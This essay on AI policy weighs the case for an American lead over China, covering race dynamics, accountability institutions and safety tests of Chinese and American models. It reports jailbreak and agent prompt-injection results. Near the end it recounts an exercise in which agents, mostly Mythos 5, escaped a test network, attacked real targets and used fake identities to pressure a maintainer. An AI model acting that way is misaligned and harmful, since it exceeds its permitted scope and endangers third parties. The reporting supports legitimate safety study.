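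This is good evidence for part of premise 1, since it shows that an authoritarian state can have a strong political motive to buy AI and that its companies can innovate while serving it. It also supports Anthropic's point about human enforcers, because security agencies that bought more facial recognition later hired fewer police staff and shifted towards skilled desk jobs.

Beraja and colleagues don't show that surveillance contracts lead to frontier models. They describe most of the new products as small inventions, and say that neither China's stability nor its success in AI comes mainly from this cycle of state contracts and innovation. They couldn't observe the political motive for each contract, so they inferred it from the contract's timing and place. They note that democracies have benefited from similar cycles, as when American military research led to the internet.

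Facial recognition and language models also need different resources. A police contract can give a company the millions of images of faces it needs to improve facial recognition, but not the tens of thousands of advanced chips needed to train a frontier language model. Anthropic cites an analysis which found that Huawei would produce only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and 2% in 2027. Another study it cites estimates that the United States would have about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector under stricter controls.

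In Anthropic's account, Chinese companies have stayed close despite this shortage because they have talented researchers, smuggle chips, rent them abroad and distil American models. Federal prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two other people with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. If this account is right, China can build near-frontier models partly by getting around American controls. Distillation can help a developer catch up, but it is much less useful for overtaking, because a developer in the lead has no better model to learn from.

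So premise 1 is true if it means that China can build models a few months behind the best. Whether China could lead is much less certain, and depends on whether the controls hold and how fast China can build its own chip industry, which the controls encourage it to do.

### Whether China is racing

Some researchers also dispute the word "would" in premise 1. In a 2025 article for The Wire China, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge and the independent researcher Kristy Loke argued that China didn't appear to be racing towards AGI. Most of the government's influential advisers doubted that AGI was imminent, its leaders had not made AGI a national target, and there was no sign of a state programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project.

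Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, published in May 2026, points out that China's AI+ initiative doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence, and that the five-year plan of March 2026 says only that China will "explore development paths" for general AI. Beijing also has not gathered the country's computing power in one place, which a state project to build AGI would probably require.

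Ó hÉigeartaigh has criticised talk of a race for much longer. *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2017) examined the risks of such rhetoric and looked for ways to describe AI development that would encourage cooperation. In later work, quoted in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Ó hÉigeartaigh argues more bluntly that the story that China is racing to reach superintelligence and dominate the world is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Repeating this story risks making it true, because China may start to race if it believes that the United States is racing against it.

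Some people who promoted this argument stood to gain from it. According to a New Yorker report that Transformer cites, Altman warned American intelligence officials in 2017 of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI would need billions of dollars in public funding to compete. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2024, opponents of a California bill that would have required safety tests of powerful models warned that it would "let China take the lead on AI". The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz financed their website.

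The rhetoric has had effects in China too. In 2025, the American researcher Samm Sacks was at a conference in Shanghai when the White House released its AI plan, whose first line says the United States is in a race for global dominance. A Chinese participant told Sacks that the plan made life very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails.

The United States has made similar mistakes before. *Are you really in a race?* compares fears about AI with the effort to beat Germany to the atomic bomb and with the "missile gap" of the late 1950s. Germany decided against a project on the American scale in 1942, and the Soviet Union decided in 1958 not to build a large force of intercontinental missiles. In both cases, the United States was racing a rival that had chosen not to race, and the main result was that dangerous weapons were built sooner.

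There are several replies. People who profit from a warning may still be right. Anyone can test a Chinese AI model, whereas American officials in the 1950s were guessing at missiles they couldn't see. In tests, the best Chinese models are only months behind American ones. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have publicly said that they are pursuing AGI. Since Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke wrote their article, Chinese companies have also begun planning far larger models and data centres. Advisers who doubt AGI can change their minds within a year, while export controls take years to have their full effect, so a government that waited for proof of China's intentions might act too late.

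These replies show that China is a serious competitor, but not that its government is racing to build superintelligence, and the evidence still suggests that it isn't. This matters most for premise 4, because the less China is racing, the less the United States needs to hurry to stay ahead, and the more harm it could do by provoking a race.

### Whether the lead is worth the haste

A short calculation shows what premise 4 requires. Suppose that catastrophe has probability a if the less accountable state leads and d if the accountable state leads. An effort to keep the lead reduces the less accountable state's chance of leading by r. But the haste involved adds h to the probability of catastrophe, whoever leads. The total risk falls only if

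r(a − d) > h.

Suppose, for illustration, that the effort reduces China's chance of leading from 30% to 10%, and that the chance of catastrophe is 25% if China leads and 15% if the United States does. The effort then lowers the risk of catastrophe by 0.2 × 0.1, or two percentage points. If haste adds more than two points to that risk, the effort does more harm than good, even though China would be the more dangerous leader.

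The repression version can justify more haste, because the difference in risk between the two possible leading states may be larger. If the chance of severe, lasting repression is 60% under one state's lead and 10% under the other's, the same effort lowers that chance by ten percentage points. The accident version depends on a smaller and less certain difference, and it can't justify any haste if accountability has no effect on accidents.

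The best reply on Anthropic's behalf is that h could be negative. Chip controls slow the rival, and the leader could use the extra time for safety. In a widely read 2024 essay, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that a "healthy lead" would let the United States "cash in" part of that lead on safety work if necessary.

But an American company that stopped for six months to do safety work would fall behind its American competitors, even if it stayed ahead of China. *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026), a pseudonymous essay from November, estimates that Anthropic will probably have a lead of less than a month to use in this way. The country's lead of 12 to 24 months therefore allows time for safety work only if the American companies slow down together or their government makes them. Amodei's September proposal addresses this problem, but Trump has been reluctant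 to add guardrails for fear of losing the lead. If the government won't use its lead for safety, it gets none of the benefit that Aschenbrenner describes.

The risks of haste could also continue indefinitely. A Lawfare article argues that competition over military AI has no finish line, and that knowledge about AI leaks and spreads quickly. Anthropic agrees that there is no finish line. If so, the leader has to earn its lead again with every generation of models and take the risks of haste each time.

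It is also unclear how much danger a short lead prevents. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but finds the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". Bauschard asks how a marginal advantage in models would turn into military domination, given that manufacturing, energy, alliances and logistics also decide wars. Anthropic's example of Mythos is a partial answer, since a model that finds software flaws is useful in an attack within weeks. The example shows how a lead could help in hacking, but not in every kind of conflict.

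The lead may do even less to limit repression inside China. The facial recognition systems that Beraja and colleagues studied reduced unrest years before today's frontier models existed. Anthropic expects newer models to make repression cheaper and more pervasive, but a two-year lead would only delay the Chinese government's access to them by two years. A lead best protects people outside China, whom Beijing could otherwise hack, pressure or threaten with a stronger army.

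Leading in AI also does not automatically spread the leader's values. In *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI*, Drexel (2026) takes the threat of authoritarian AI seriously but doubts that either the United States or China will gain a lasting advantage. American engineers designed the internet to be open and decentralised, yet China turned it into a system of surveillance and censorship, with help from American companies, and now exports the tools. Drexel worries that cheap authoritarian AI could outsell slightly better American products. That would make export rules and diplomacy at least as important as a frontier lead.

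### What a race would do to the rival

A rival's reaction can reverse the case for racing. The essay *Counter considerations on AI arms races* states the pro-race position as a separate thesis, which requires the effort to remain America's best bet even if it triggers a hostile response from its rivals or allies.

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that it would not. They start by accepting, as supporters of a race to superintelligence do, that the first state to build it will gain a decisive military advantage and that governments understand this. Then they ask what a rational rival would do.

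If China could see that the United States would soon be able to disarm it, China would have a strong reason to sabotage or attack the project first. The United States might try to keep its progress secret, but the data centres would be too large to hide. Strong security could stop China from stealing the model to keep pace, but that would give China a greater reason to attack. China would hold back only if it thought it might win the race, which would mean the race was close and left no time to spare for safety.

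If AI could give one state a decisive advantage, as this argument assumes, losing control of it would also be more dangerous. A system that can defeat any army is also a threat to the state that built it. Its abilities would have to grow very quickly to put that state so far ahead of every rival, and researchers would have little time to learn how to control it.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that states are in a trust dilemma, where each would hold back if it expected the other to. The table shows what one state gets in their example.

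| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| State holds back | 10 | 0 |
| State races | 2 | 1 |

If p is the chance that the rival holds back, restraint is worth 10p and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p). Restraint is better when p is more than one in nine, or about 11%, so inspections wouldn't have to be perfect. But the numbers are only an illustration, and the threshold is sensitive to them. If mutual restraint were worth 3 instead of 10, each state would need to be more than 50% confident that the other would hold back.

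Katzke and Futerman give another example to show why a government might race anyway. Suppose the United States thinks there is a 10% chance that it would lose control of its own superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States waits. If it considers the two outcomes equally bad, it will go ahead, despite the risk to humanity. An agreement that reduced the 20% to 5% would reverse the decision. Much therefore depends on whether the two states can check what the other is doing. Katzke and Futerman think this is possible because training currently needs enormous data centres, but they admit that more efficient methods could make a project easier to hide.

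Much of this criticism doesn't apply to someone who wants a lead but doubts that superintelligence will be decisive. China has less reason to attack if an American lead wouldn't be decisive, and Katzke and Futerman themselves distinguish a general technological lead from a race to superintelligence. But then falling behind is also less dangerous, so there is less reason to hurry. Anthropic's position is somewhere in between. Its paper describes a continuing contest instead of a single victory, but its good scenario includes an "overwhelming" American advantage that deters aggression, and Katzke and Futerman expect a rival to find a similar advantage intolerable.

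### A ruling party's own reason to control AI

The strongest counter-argument, which concerns premises 2 and 3, is that a party determined to keep power has its own reason to prevent AI it can't control. Victor Shih, a specialist in Chinese politics, has discussed this possibility on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast. Amodei describes powerful AI as "a country of geniuses" in a data centre, which a ruling party might well see as a threat. The more someone believes that the Chinese Communist Party cares only about power, the more they should expect it to guard against a system that could take that power away.

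The Party can also place officials inside companies and stop a training run without a new law or a court's permission. Its censors already react strongly to anything that might organise people outside its control, whether or not the content is friendly to the Party. The Party has a motive to intervene without pressure from journalists or voters, so independent examiners might add little.

This is a good reply to the claim that an authoritarian government wouldn't care about losing control of AI, but a much weaker reply to the claim that it wouldn't find out about a problem in time. In a one-party state, people can report a problem to their superiors, but they can't safely take it to a newspaper, a court or the public.

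An engineer at a Chinese developer might notice that a new model behaves differently when it seems to be under test, and tell a manager who has promised investors a release next month. The manager would tell the company's leaders, who would tell a local official with growth targets to meet, who would decide what to tell Beijing. As an invented example, if each of these four reports has an 80% chance of passing on the warning intact, it reaches the top only 41% of the time. Adding a separate public route that works 30% of the time would raise the chance to 59%. Even an unreliable outside channel is valuable when every inside channel relies on people who have a reason to hide the problem.

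Chinese leaders wanted fewer mining deaths, but mine owners and local officials still hid accidents from them. Leaders can learn what such people hide through confidential reports from state journalists or the secret police, but these reports help only if leaders act on them. The KGB's warning about Chernobyl didn't prevent the disaster.

Leaders who have a motive to prevent the danger will not act unless they also believe it is real. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* points out that policymakers anywhere may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction because they have no experience of it.

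Finally, the Party's interest in survival motivates it to prevent only dangers to itself, so it gives Beijing little reason to worry about a model that helps criminals attack hospitals abroad. That interest also strengthens the repression version of the argument, because a party that fears losing power has a strong reason to use AI against its opponents.

The counter-argument therefore weakens the accident version but does not refute it. An authoritarian government may quickly stop a danger that its leaders can see, but it may be slow to learn of one if their subordinates can hide it. Some cooperation may also be possible, because no government gains if another loses control of its AI. During the Cold War, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

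### Whether the leader would stay accountable

The argument favours accountable states, so it supports a lead by the United States only as long as the United States remains accountable. A race to develop AI could make it less accountable.

Katzke and Futerman argue that a system powerful enough to dominate other states would give whoever controlled it the same advantage at home. A company, a project leader or part of the security establishment could overpower the rest of the country, which would make a coup much easier. Democracies rely partly on soldiers who refuse illegal orders. Anthropic's warning that AI could free rulers from depending on human enforcers applies to any ruler, including an elected one who doesn't want to leave office.

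Racing would weaken accountability, because a government in a race wants speed and secrecy. In 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AGI. Such a programme would hide the most powerful models from the courts, journalists and outside researchers whose scrutiny is the reason to prefer an American lead. The history of American nuclear weapons plants shows that a democracy can keep dangers secret for a long time once it treats them as military matters.

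A supporter of the lead can reply that a democracy with damaged institutions still has ways to repair them, while a one-party state has no elections that could remove its leaders. This is a good reason to prefer that a democracy lead, even in a bad period. But it depends on the damage being reversible, and an AI system that made its controllers impossible to remove would end the ability to correct mistakes. Premise 4 therefore requires protecting that ability as well as staying ahead.

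Anthropic and the American government have already clashed over such limits. The company sought assurances that the government would not use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for autonomous weapons. The government refused to accept any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. By November 2026, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, a federal court in California had found one such designation unconstitutional retaliation, while an appeals court had upheld another under a different law. Anthropic could at least take the government to court, and won once, which is far more than a Chinese company could expect. But the outcome so far doesn't guarantee that an American lead would keep AI out of domestic surveillance.

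People in China can make the same argument in reverse. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) describes a blog post by Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek, that spread widely in September. Liu fears that a few technology companies will control most resources and the best AI, and doesn't trust Anthropic or OpenAI to make advanced AI cheap and open to everyone. Liu especially doesn't want Anthropic to control the most advanced systems. Nobody in China can vote for the American officials who regulate Anthropic, so from Liu's position the American company is unaccountable. Liu also argues that slowing down would be pointless because other companies would build the same models anyway.

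## Who can examine a frontier developer in China and in the United States

The case for an American lead assumes that Chinese developers face fewer independent examiners (premise 2) and that their models are more dangerous as a result (premise 3). Testing premise 2 requires checking what each body that could question a developer can demand and impose. For premise 3, there are direct tests of how Chinese and American models respond to dangerous requests.

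| Body | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Regulators | Can inspect a developer, demand details of its training data and suspend its service | Federal agencies can demand documents; California can fine a developer that breaks its own safety policy |
| Legislature | Can pass laws, but doesn't question companies independently of the Party | Can summon executives and documents; can change the law |
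| Courts | Can award damages, but answer to the Party | Can force a company to hand over documents, award damages and forbid conduct |
| Press | Can expose what the propaganda authorities allow | Can publish almost anything, but has no formal power |
| Employees | Can report to superiors or officials, with little protection if they go public | Can go public; California protects some safety staff from retaliation |
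| Outside evaluators | Can test any model that is already public | Can also test some models before release, if the developer agrees |
| Investors | Can demand financial disclosures and withhold money | Same |

### Regulators

The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, has more direct power over a chatbot than any American agency. Under rules from 2023, its officials can inspect a developer and require it to explain its training data and algorithms. Developers also have to register a public chatbot before launch, mainly so that officials can check its political content. Between April and June 2025, the agency took action against more than 3,500 AI products, including unregistered services and apps that made fake nude images. But there is no known case of the agency stopping a frontier model because the model might help someone build a weapon or might escape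 control.

The United States has no binding federal safety standard for frontier models. In December 2026, Transformer described three major bills in Congress that would let the government block dangerous models. None of the bills had become law. Federal agencies therefore rely on powers that Congress created for other purposes. The Commerce Department, for example, used export controls against Anthropic in June. In September 2025, the Federal Trade Commission, a consumer protection agency, ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and xAI, to explain how they test chatbots for harm to children.

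California and New York have gone further. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a policy on catastrophic risks and follow it. They must also publish a report with each new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, a similar law passed in December 2025, requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours.

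In February 2026, a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the company's own policy seemed to require. OpenAI denied breaking the law and said its policy was ambiguously worded. The law mostly holds developers to their own promises, so a developer can reduce its legal exposure by promising less. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, about a thousandth of one per cent of what OpenAI and Anthropic together earn in a year.

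Regulators therefore provide the weakest evidence for premise 2. Chinese regulators can act faster than American ones and face fewer legal obstacles, but they answer only to the Party, so nobody outside the Party can make them ask about a danger they have overlooked.

### Legislatures and courts

China's constitution gives its legislature, the National People's Congress, the power to supervise the government, but the Party controls the congress's membership and agenda. The congress's standing committee amended the Cybersecurity Law in October 2025 to call for better monitoring of AI risks. The government included drafting a general AI law in its plans for 2023 and 2024, but left it out of its plan for 2025.

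Members of the US Congress can question companies whether or not the president approves. In December 2025, a House committee heard from an Anthropic executive about a spying campaign in which hackers had used the company's Claude model. Anthropic had itself disclosed the campaign and linked the hackers to the Chinese state. The committee couldn't fine Anthropic, but it could make the company explain in public how its safeguards had failed.

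Courts can impose much larger penalties. In September 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a class action by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. That is 1,500 times the maximum fine for a violation of California's safety law. The authors had a strong case because copyright law is old and sets damages for each work, while a person who fears a future catastrophe has no comparable law to rely on.

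People in the United States can bring very different complaints about AI developers to court, as two lawsuits from the autumn of 2026 show. In September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing AI development was an illegal agreement among competitors, the Associated Press reported. In November, Public Citizen and other non-profits sued several of the same companies in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models. The non-profits relied on California's laws against unfair business practices and on the companies' own warnings about danger to humanity, according to Claims Journal, an insurance news site. Although the second lawsuit could force developers to be more cautious, the first could penalize them for caution, so access to courts doesn't automatically make developers safer.

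Chinese citizens can sue AI companies too. An internet court in Hangzhou decided what Chinese media called the country's first case about an AI "hallucination", or invented fact. A chatbot had given a user false information about a university and promised compensation if the information was wrong. The court ruled that this promise didn't bind the company, which was liable only if it had been at fault. It found no fault, partly because the company had warned users about errors and taken reasonable steps to reduce them.

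An American judge might well have reached the same result. The two systems differ more when many victims want to act together or the defendant is important to the state. Chinese courts are under Party leadership and often refuse politically sensitive cases. An AI accident that hurt thousands of people would probably count as one.

### Journalists and employees

In August 2025, Reuters published parts of an internal Meta document that permitted the company's chatbots to hold romantic conversations with children. Meta confirmed the document was genuine and said it had removed those passages after Reuters asked about them. A senator then opened an investigation and demanded more documents.

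Chinese journalists also expose wrongdoing by technology companies, within limits that the authorities set. In March 2026, the state broadcaster's annual consumer-rights programme showed how marketing firms planted false product claims online so that chatbots would repeat them. The investigation was useful to the public, but its targets were small firms that no official had a reason to protect. A similar investigation of a leading developer's safety tests would need permission from authorities who want that developer to succeed.

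Employees know about problems that outsiders could not find. SB 53 forbids large developers from retaliating against staff who report catastrophic dangers, but it covers only employees whose jobs involve assessing or managing those risks. Other employees have to rely on publicity. In September 2026, Jacob Coxon, who had worked on training new models, resigned from Anthropic and wrote that neither it nor OpenAI was "acting with responsibility" (Jones, 2026, *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, defended the company's efforts but publicly agreed that it had no plan yet for controlling superintelligence. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%.

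Chinese employees sometimes speak out. In July 2025, an anonymous writer who claimed to work on Huawei's Pangu models alleged on GitHub, an American-owned code-sharing site, that colleagues had copied rival models, including Alibaba's Qwen, and presented the results as original. The writer described being afraid of the consequences. Huawei had already denied a similar allegation. No independent body established whether this accusation of dishonesty was true, and an engineer who wanted to warn the public about a dangerous model would have the same problem.

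### Outside evaluators and investors

Outside evaluators have the technical skill that judges and journalists lack, but they usually need the developer's permission. The UK AI Security Institute has tested many leading American models before release, sometimes with safeguards switched off to measure what the models can do. No law requires companies to take part. In September 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without submitting it for testing, the first time it had bypassed the institute. Jones reports that Anthropic gave only American organisations access at first and was working with the US government to extend it. The company's earlier trouble with export controls may therefore explain the decision better than a wish to avoid scrutiny. The institute later tested a pre-release version of the next model, Mythos 5.2.

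China's practice of publishing model weights makes its developers easier to examine in one respect. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, could test Z.ai's GLM-5.2 without permission by downloading the weights from Hugging Face and running them on its own servers. Outsiders can't test Anthropic's or OpenAI's best models this way because the companies don't publish the weights.

But an outsider can usually test an open-weight model only after its release, when the developer can no longer withdraw it. Kimi K3 was a partial exception. Moonshot opened its service on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI released their findings on 23 July, which left Moonshot four days to respond to the finding that its safeguards had not stopped the model from attempting offensive hacking. Neither institute could require Moonshot to delay publishing the weights.

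China has its own evaluators. In February 2025, soon after DeepSeek's success, researchers at the state-owned telecommunications company China Unicom tested two of its models. *Safety Evaluation of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025) used multiple-choice questions to check whether the models could recognise risky content, and risky requests to check whether they refused. The tests covered discrimination, "violation of values", commercial violations, infringement of rights and the security needs of specific services. These areas match the categories in China's content rules, so a model could pass without being tested on whether it would help make a biological weapon.

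Investors have the most direct influence over a company that needs money, but they have rarely used it for safety. When SoftBank agreed in March 2025 to lead a $40 billion investment in OpenAI, it reserved the right to cut the amount to $20 billion if OpenAI didn't restructure as a for-profit company by the end of the year. In China, Z.ai became the first major AI developer to sell shares to the public in January 2026. By July its market value had grown from $7 billion to $65 billion, according to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), although the company had published no results on GLM-5.2's safeguards. Neither company's investors made evidence of safety a condition of investing.

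Premise 2 is therefore broadly right about courts, journalists, employees and legislators. It is wrong about investors, who show little interest in examining developers in either country. It is only half right about evaluators, because they can examine an open Chinese model more freely than a closed American one.

### What Chinese frameworks ask developers to do

At least one official body in China has addressed catastrophic risks from AI. In September 2025, TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, published version 2.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework. The framework covers the misuse of AI to obtain knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and the possibility that humans lose control of advanced systems. It also warns that flaws in an open-source model can spread to every product built on it. Version 2.0 adds a principle about preventing loss of control,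 which the 2024 version lacked, and a way of grading risks by a system's purpose, level of intelligence and scale of use. It also recommends that people be able to intervene and shut a system down.

The framework is official guidance, not law, so a developer can't be fined for ignoring it. But TC260 also writes the technical standards that Chinese regulators use, and its requirements for generative AI already shape what developers test before registering a chatbot. If TC260 turned its advice on weapons and loss of control into a similar standard, China could have a binding safety test before the United States.

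In July 2025, Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, and Concordia AI, a Beijing-based safety organisation, published a more detailed plan, the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework. It resembles the policies of American developers. For each danger, such as hacking, biological weapons or loss of control, it proposes two thresholds. If a model crosses the "yellow line", an early warning, its developer should add safeguards and restrict use. If it crosses the "red line", which marks an unacceptable risk, the developer should stop deploying it and, if necessary, stop developing it.

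Shanghai AI Laboratory then applied these thresholds to recent Chinese and American models and found that none crossed a red line. Most were above the yellow line for persuasion and manipulation, and the laboratory couldn't rule out that most were above it for biological and chemical risks. None had crossed it for hacking, but that result is now badly out of date because newer models from both countries can attack a simulated company network on their own. The laboratory also trains its own models, so it is not entirely independent of the industry it examines.

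Few Chinese companies have adopted a comparable policy. Seventeen of them, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed safety commitments in December 2024, promising to test their models and be more transparent. Z.ai had promised at a summit in Seoul earlier that year to publish a policy on severe risks. But a December 2025 survey by the American evaluation group METR found such policies at 12 companies, none of them Chinese. One of the 12 was G42 of the United Arab Emirates, which is an authoritarian state.

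Chinese developers also publish few safety test results. Anthropic wrote in May 2026 that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025, and that none had disclosed tests for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks. Anthropic competes with these companies. Its count covers only published results, so some of the other ten may have run tests without publishing the results, which leaves outsiders unable to assess them.

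DeepSeek provided more information in September 2025, when the journal *Nature* published its paper on R1. Specialists reviewed the paper before publication, which is rare for a paper on a leading model. DeepSeek reported that R1 on its own was moderately safe, about as safe as OpenAI's GPT-4o, but that it became much more likely to give harmful answers when users tried to get around its safeguards. The company said this weakness was common in open models. The referees had no legal power over DeepSeek, but they could recommend rejection, and the company evidently valued the journal's approval enough to answer them.

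### What safety tests have found

Shortly afterwards, CAISI published a harsher assessment of DeepSeek, comparing three of its models with four American ones (GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss and Claude Opus 4). Testers sent openly malicious requests using a common jailbreak, a technique for getting around safeguards. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, complied with 94% of the requests, while the American models complied with 8%. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* gives ranges of 95 to 100% and 5 to 12% from the same evaluation.

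CAISI also tested agents, which can read emails and use other software on a user's behalf. An attacker can hide instructions in an email to make the agent work against its user. Agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely to follow such instructions as those built on leading American models.

Tests of newer models have had more mixed results. Anthropic cites *An Independent Safety Evaluation of Kimi K2.5*, from April 2026, which found that Moonshot's model refused far fewer requests related to weapons of mass destruction than American frontier models did. The paper notes that Moonshot had released the model without a safety evaluation. It also found that Kimi K2.5 didn't appear to have long-term malicious goals and was less able than frontier models to attack computer systems on its own.

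| Model | Date of results | Danger tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | September 2025 | Openly malicious requests, with a jailbreak | Complied with 94%; American models with 8% |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | September 2025 | Hidden instructions to agents | 12 times as likely to follow them as leading American models |
| Kimi K2.5 | April 2026 | Requests related to weapons of mass destruction | Refused far fewer than American models |
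| GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | Openly malicious hacking requests | Refused most, even with a jailbreak |
| GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | Hacking tasks without an openly malicious purpose | Refused none of 10 |
| GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | Sensitive biology questions | Answered more than American models, fewer than other Chinese models |
| GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | Hidden instructions to agents | Resisted all 31 publicly known attacks |
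| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | Offensive hacking tasks | Safeguards did not prevent attempts |

GLM-5.2 did much better than DeepSeek's models of the previous year. It refused most of the 30 clearly malicious hacking requests CAISI gave it. The best of 30 public jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. It also resisted attacks on agents better than other open-weight models, but an automated CAISI system that kept designing new attacks succeeded against it sooner than against closed American models.

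The model's weakness was that it judged requests by their phrasing. It usually refused requests that openly described a crime, but it worked on all ten tasks that asked for a tool to break into software without giving a malicious reason. A criminal can therefore get help by leaving out the motive. But security professionals have legitimate reasons to build such tools, so a developer that blocks these requests also blocks some useful research.

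Politics may have influenced CAISI's results. Trump's AI plan directs CAISI to evaluate Chinese models, and when it published the DeepSeek results, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced that "American AI dominates". But the independent finding on Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek's own paper are broadly consistent with CAISI's results, and CAISI also reported GLM-5.2's strengths.

CAISI's biology test measured whether a model answered and how much detail it gave, but not whether the answer was correct. A model adds much danger only if it both answers dangerous requests and is capable enough to help. American developers have the more capable models, so a failure of their safeguards could be worse. Chinese developers publish less capable models with weaker safeguards, and that risk grows as the models improve, because their weights stay available permanently.

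### What explains the gap

Weak accountability may be one reason Chinese models comply more often, but open release probably explains part of the gap. Besides relying on a model's own refusals, American companies run separate filters that check what users ask and what the model answers. In the GLM-5.2 assessment, CAISI tested the American models' safeguards as the public encounters them, with these filters on. It ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers, without any filters that Z.ai may use on its service, and warned that tests of that service might give different results.

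Suppose a model refuses 70% of harmful requests, and a filter stops 90% of the rest. Only 3% of harmful requests succeed through the company's own service, but 30% succeed when someone downloads the same model and runs it without the filter. The downloaded model would look ten times as dangerous, although its training was the same.

The comparison still reflects the risk to the public, because criminals can download the model too. But it measures the effect of publishing weights as well as the developer's care. Separate results for gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model, would help distinguish the two, but NIST's summary gives only a combined figure for the American models. Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI trained a version to be as harmful as possible in biology and hacking, to see what a criminal might achieve with it. A developer can therefore test a model thoroughly and still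 release its weights, at least if it can afford the testing.

Safety work also takes money. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how the company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and froze changes to its training tasks for roughly a month to repair them. Z.ai's revenue in 2025 was $105 million. A company of that size, competing with dozens of others in China, would find it much harder to stop other work for a month.

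But wealthy companies can neglect safety as well. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against the unchecked development of advanced AI, graded eight developers in December 2025. Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+. Two other American developers under the same laws, xAI and Meta, scored in the D range, as did the Chinese developers Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai. Meta and Alibaba are rich, and xAI had raised billions of dollars. The grades partly reflect what companies publish, so they understate any safety work kept private.

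A developer's age explains little about whether it reports safety results. DeepSeek and Moonshot were founded in 2023 and might have had less time to build safety teams, but Z.ai was founded in 2019, two years before Anthropic, and still reported no safeguard results for GLM-5.2.

That leaves the political system, which could affect safeguards through what officials ask about. Chinese developers must satisfy a regulator that checks content closely, so they have a strong reason to spend their limited money on content compliance. They have less reason to test for biological weapons risks, because no regulator requires it and victims abroad would struggle to sue them. The lack of examiners could plausibly weaken safeguards in this way, which fits the results on weapons-related requests. But GLM-5.2 improved on DeepSeek's results within a year under the same political system, so the system doesn't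 determine a developer's level of safety.

A better test would compare closed models with closed ones and open models with open ones. ByteDance is rich and keeps Doubao closed, so testing Doubao through its own service would remove two of the competing explanations. If its safeguards were still much weaker than those of American services, that would considerably strengthen the case for premise 3. Until someone publishes such a comparison, the tests support the claim that the Chinese models tested have weaker safeguards against dangerous requests, but don't establish that weak accountability is the cause.

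### The July 2026 incident

American developers also fail, even under the scrutiny of well-known evaluators. On 28 July 2026, security staff at Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) noticed unusual data leaving its research systems. They found that AI agents had been acting against real people and organisations on the internet for up to three days during a hacking exercise, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026).

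The institute had run the exercise 122 times with seven models, asking the agents to solve a security puzzle on a simulated network. In ten runs, an agent went beyond that network, taking 19 unauthorised actions in all. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public software project and created fake identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and the institute found no evidence that anyone was harmed.

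The test conditions contributed to this. The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' hacking filters, conditions the public never encounters. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also led the agent to treat the puzzle as unsolvable by permitted means. But agents also misbehaved in runs where they had everything they needed.

It was also unclear whether the model knew that its targets were real. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the exercise in simulation to find out. Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation, but its justifications were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies,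 although the problem was worst in Mythos 5.

So the company that argues most strongly for an American lead on safety grounds built a model that attacked strangers to finish a test. This shows that a model can behave badly even when many examiners can scrutinize its developer. It doesn't refute premise 3, since Chinese models might do worse under the same conditions.

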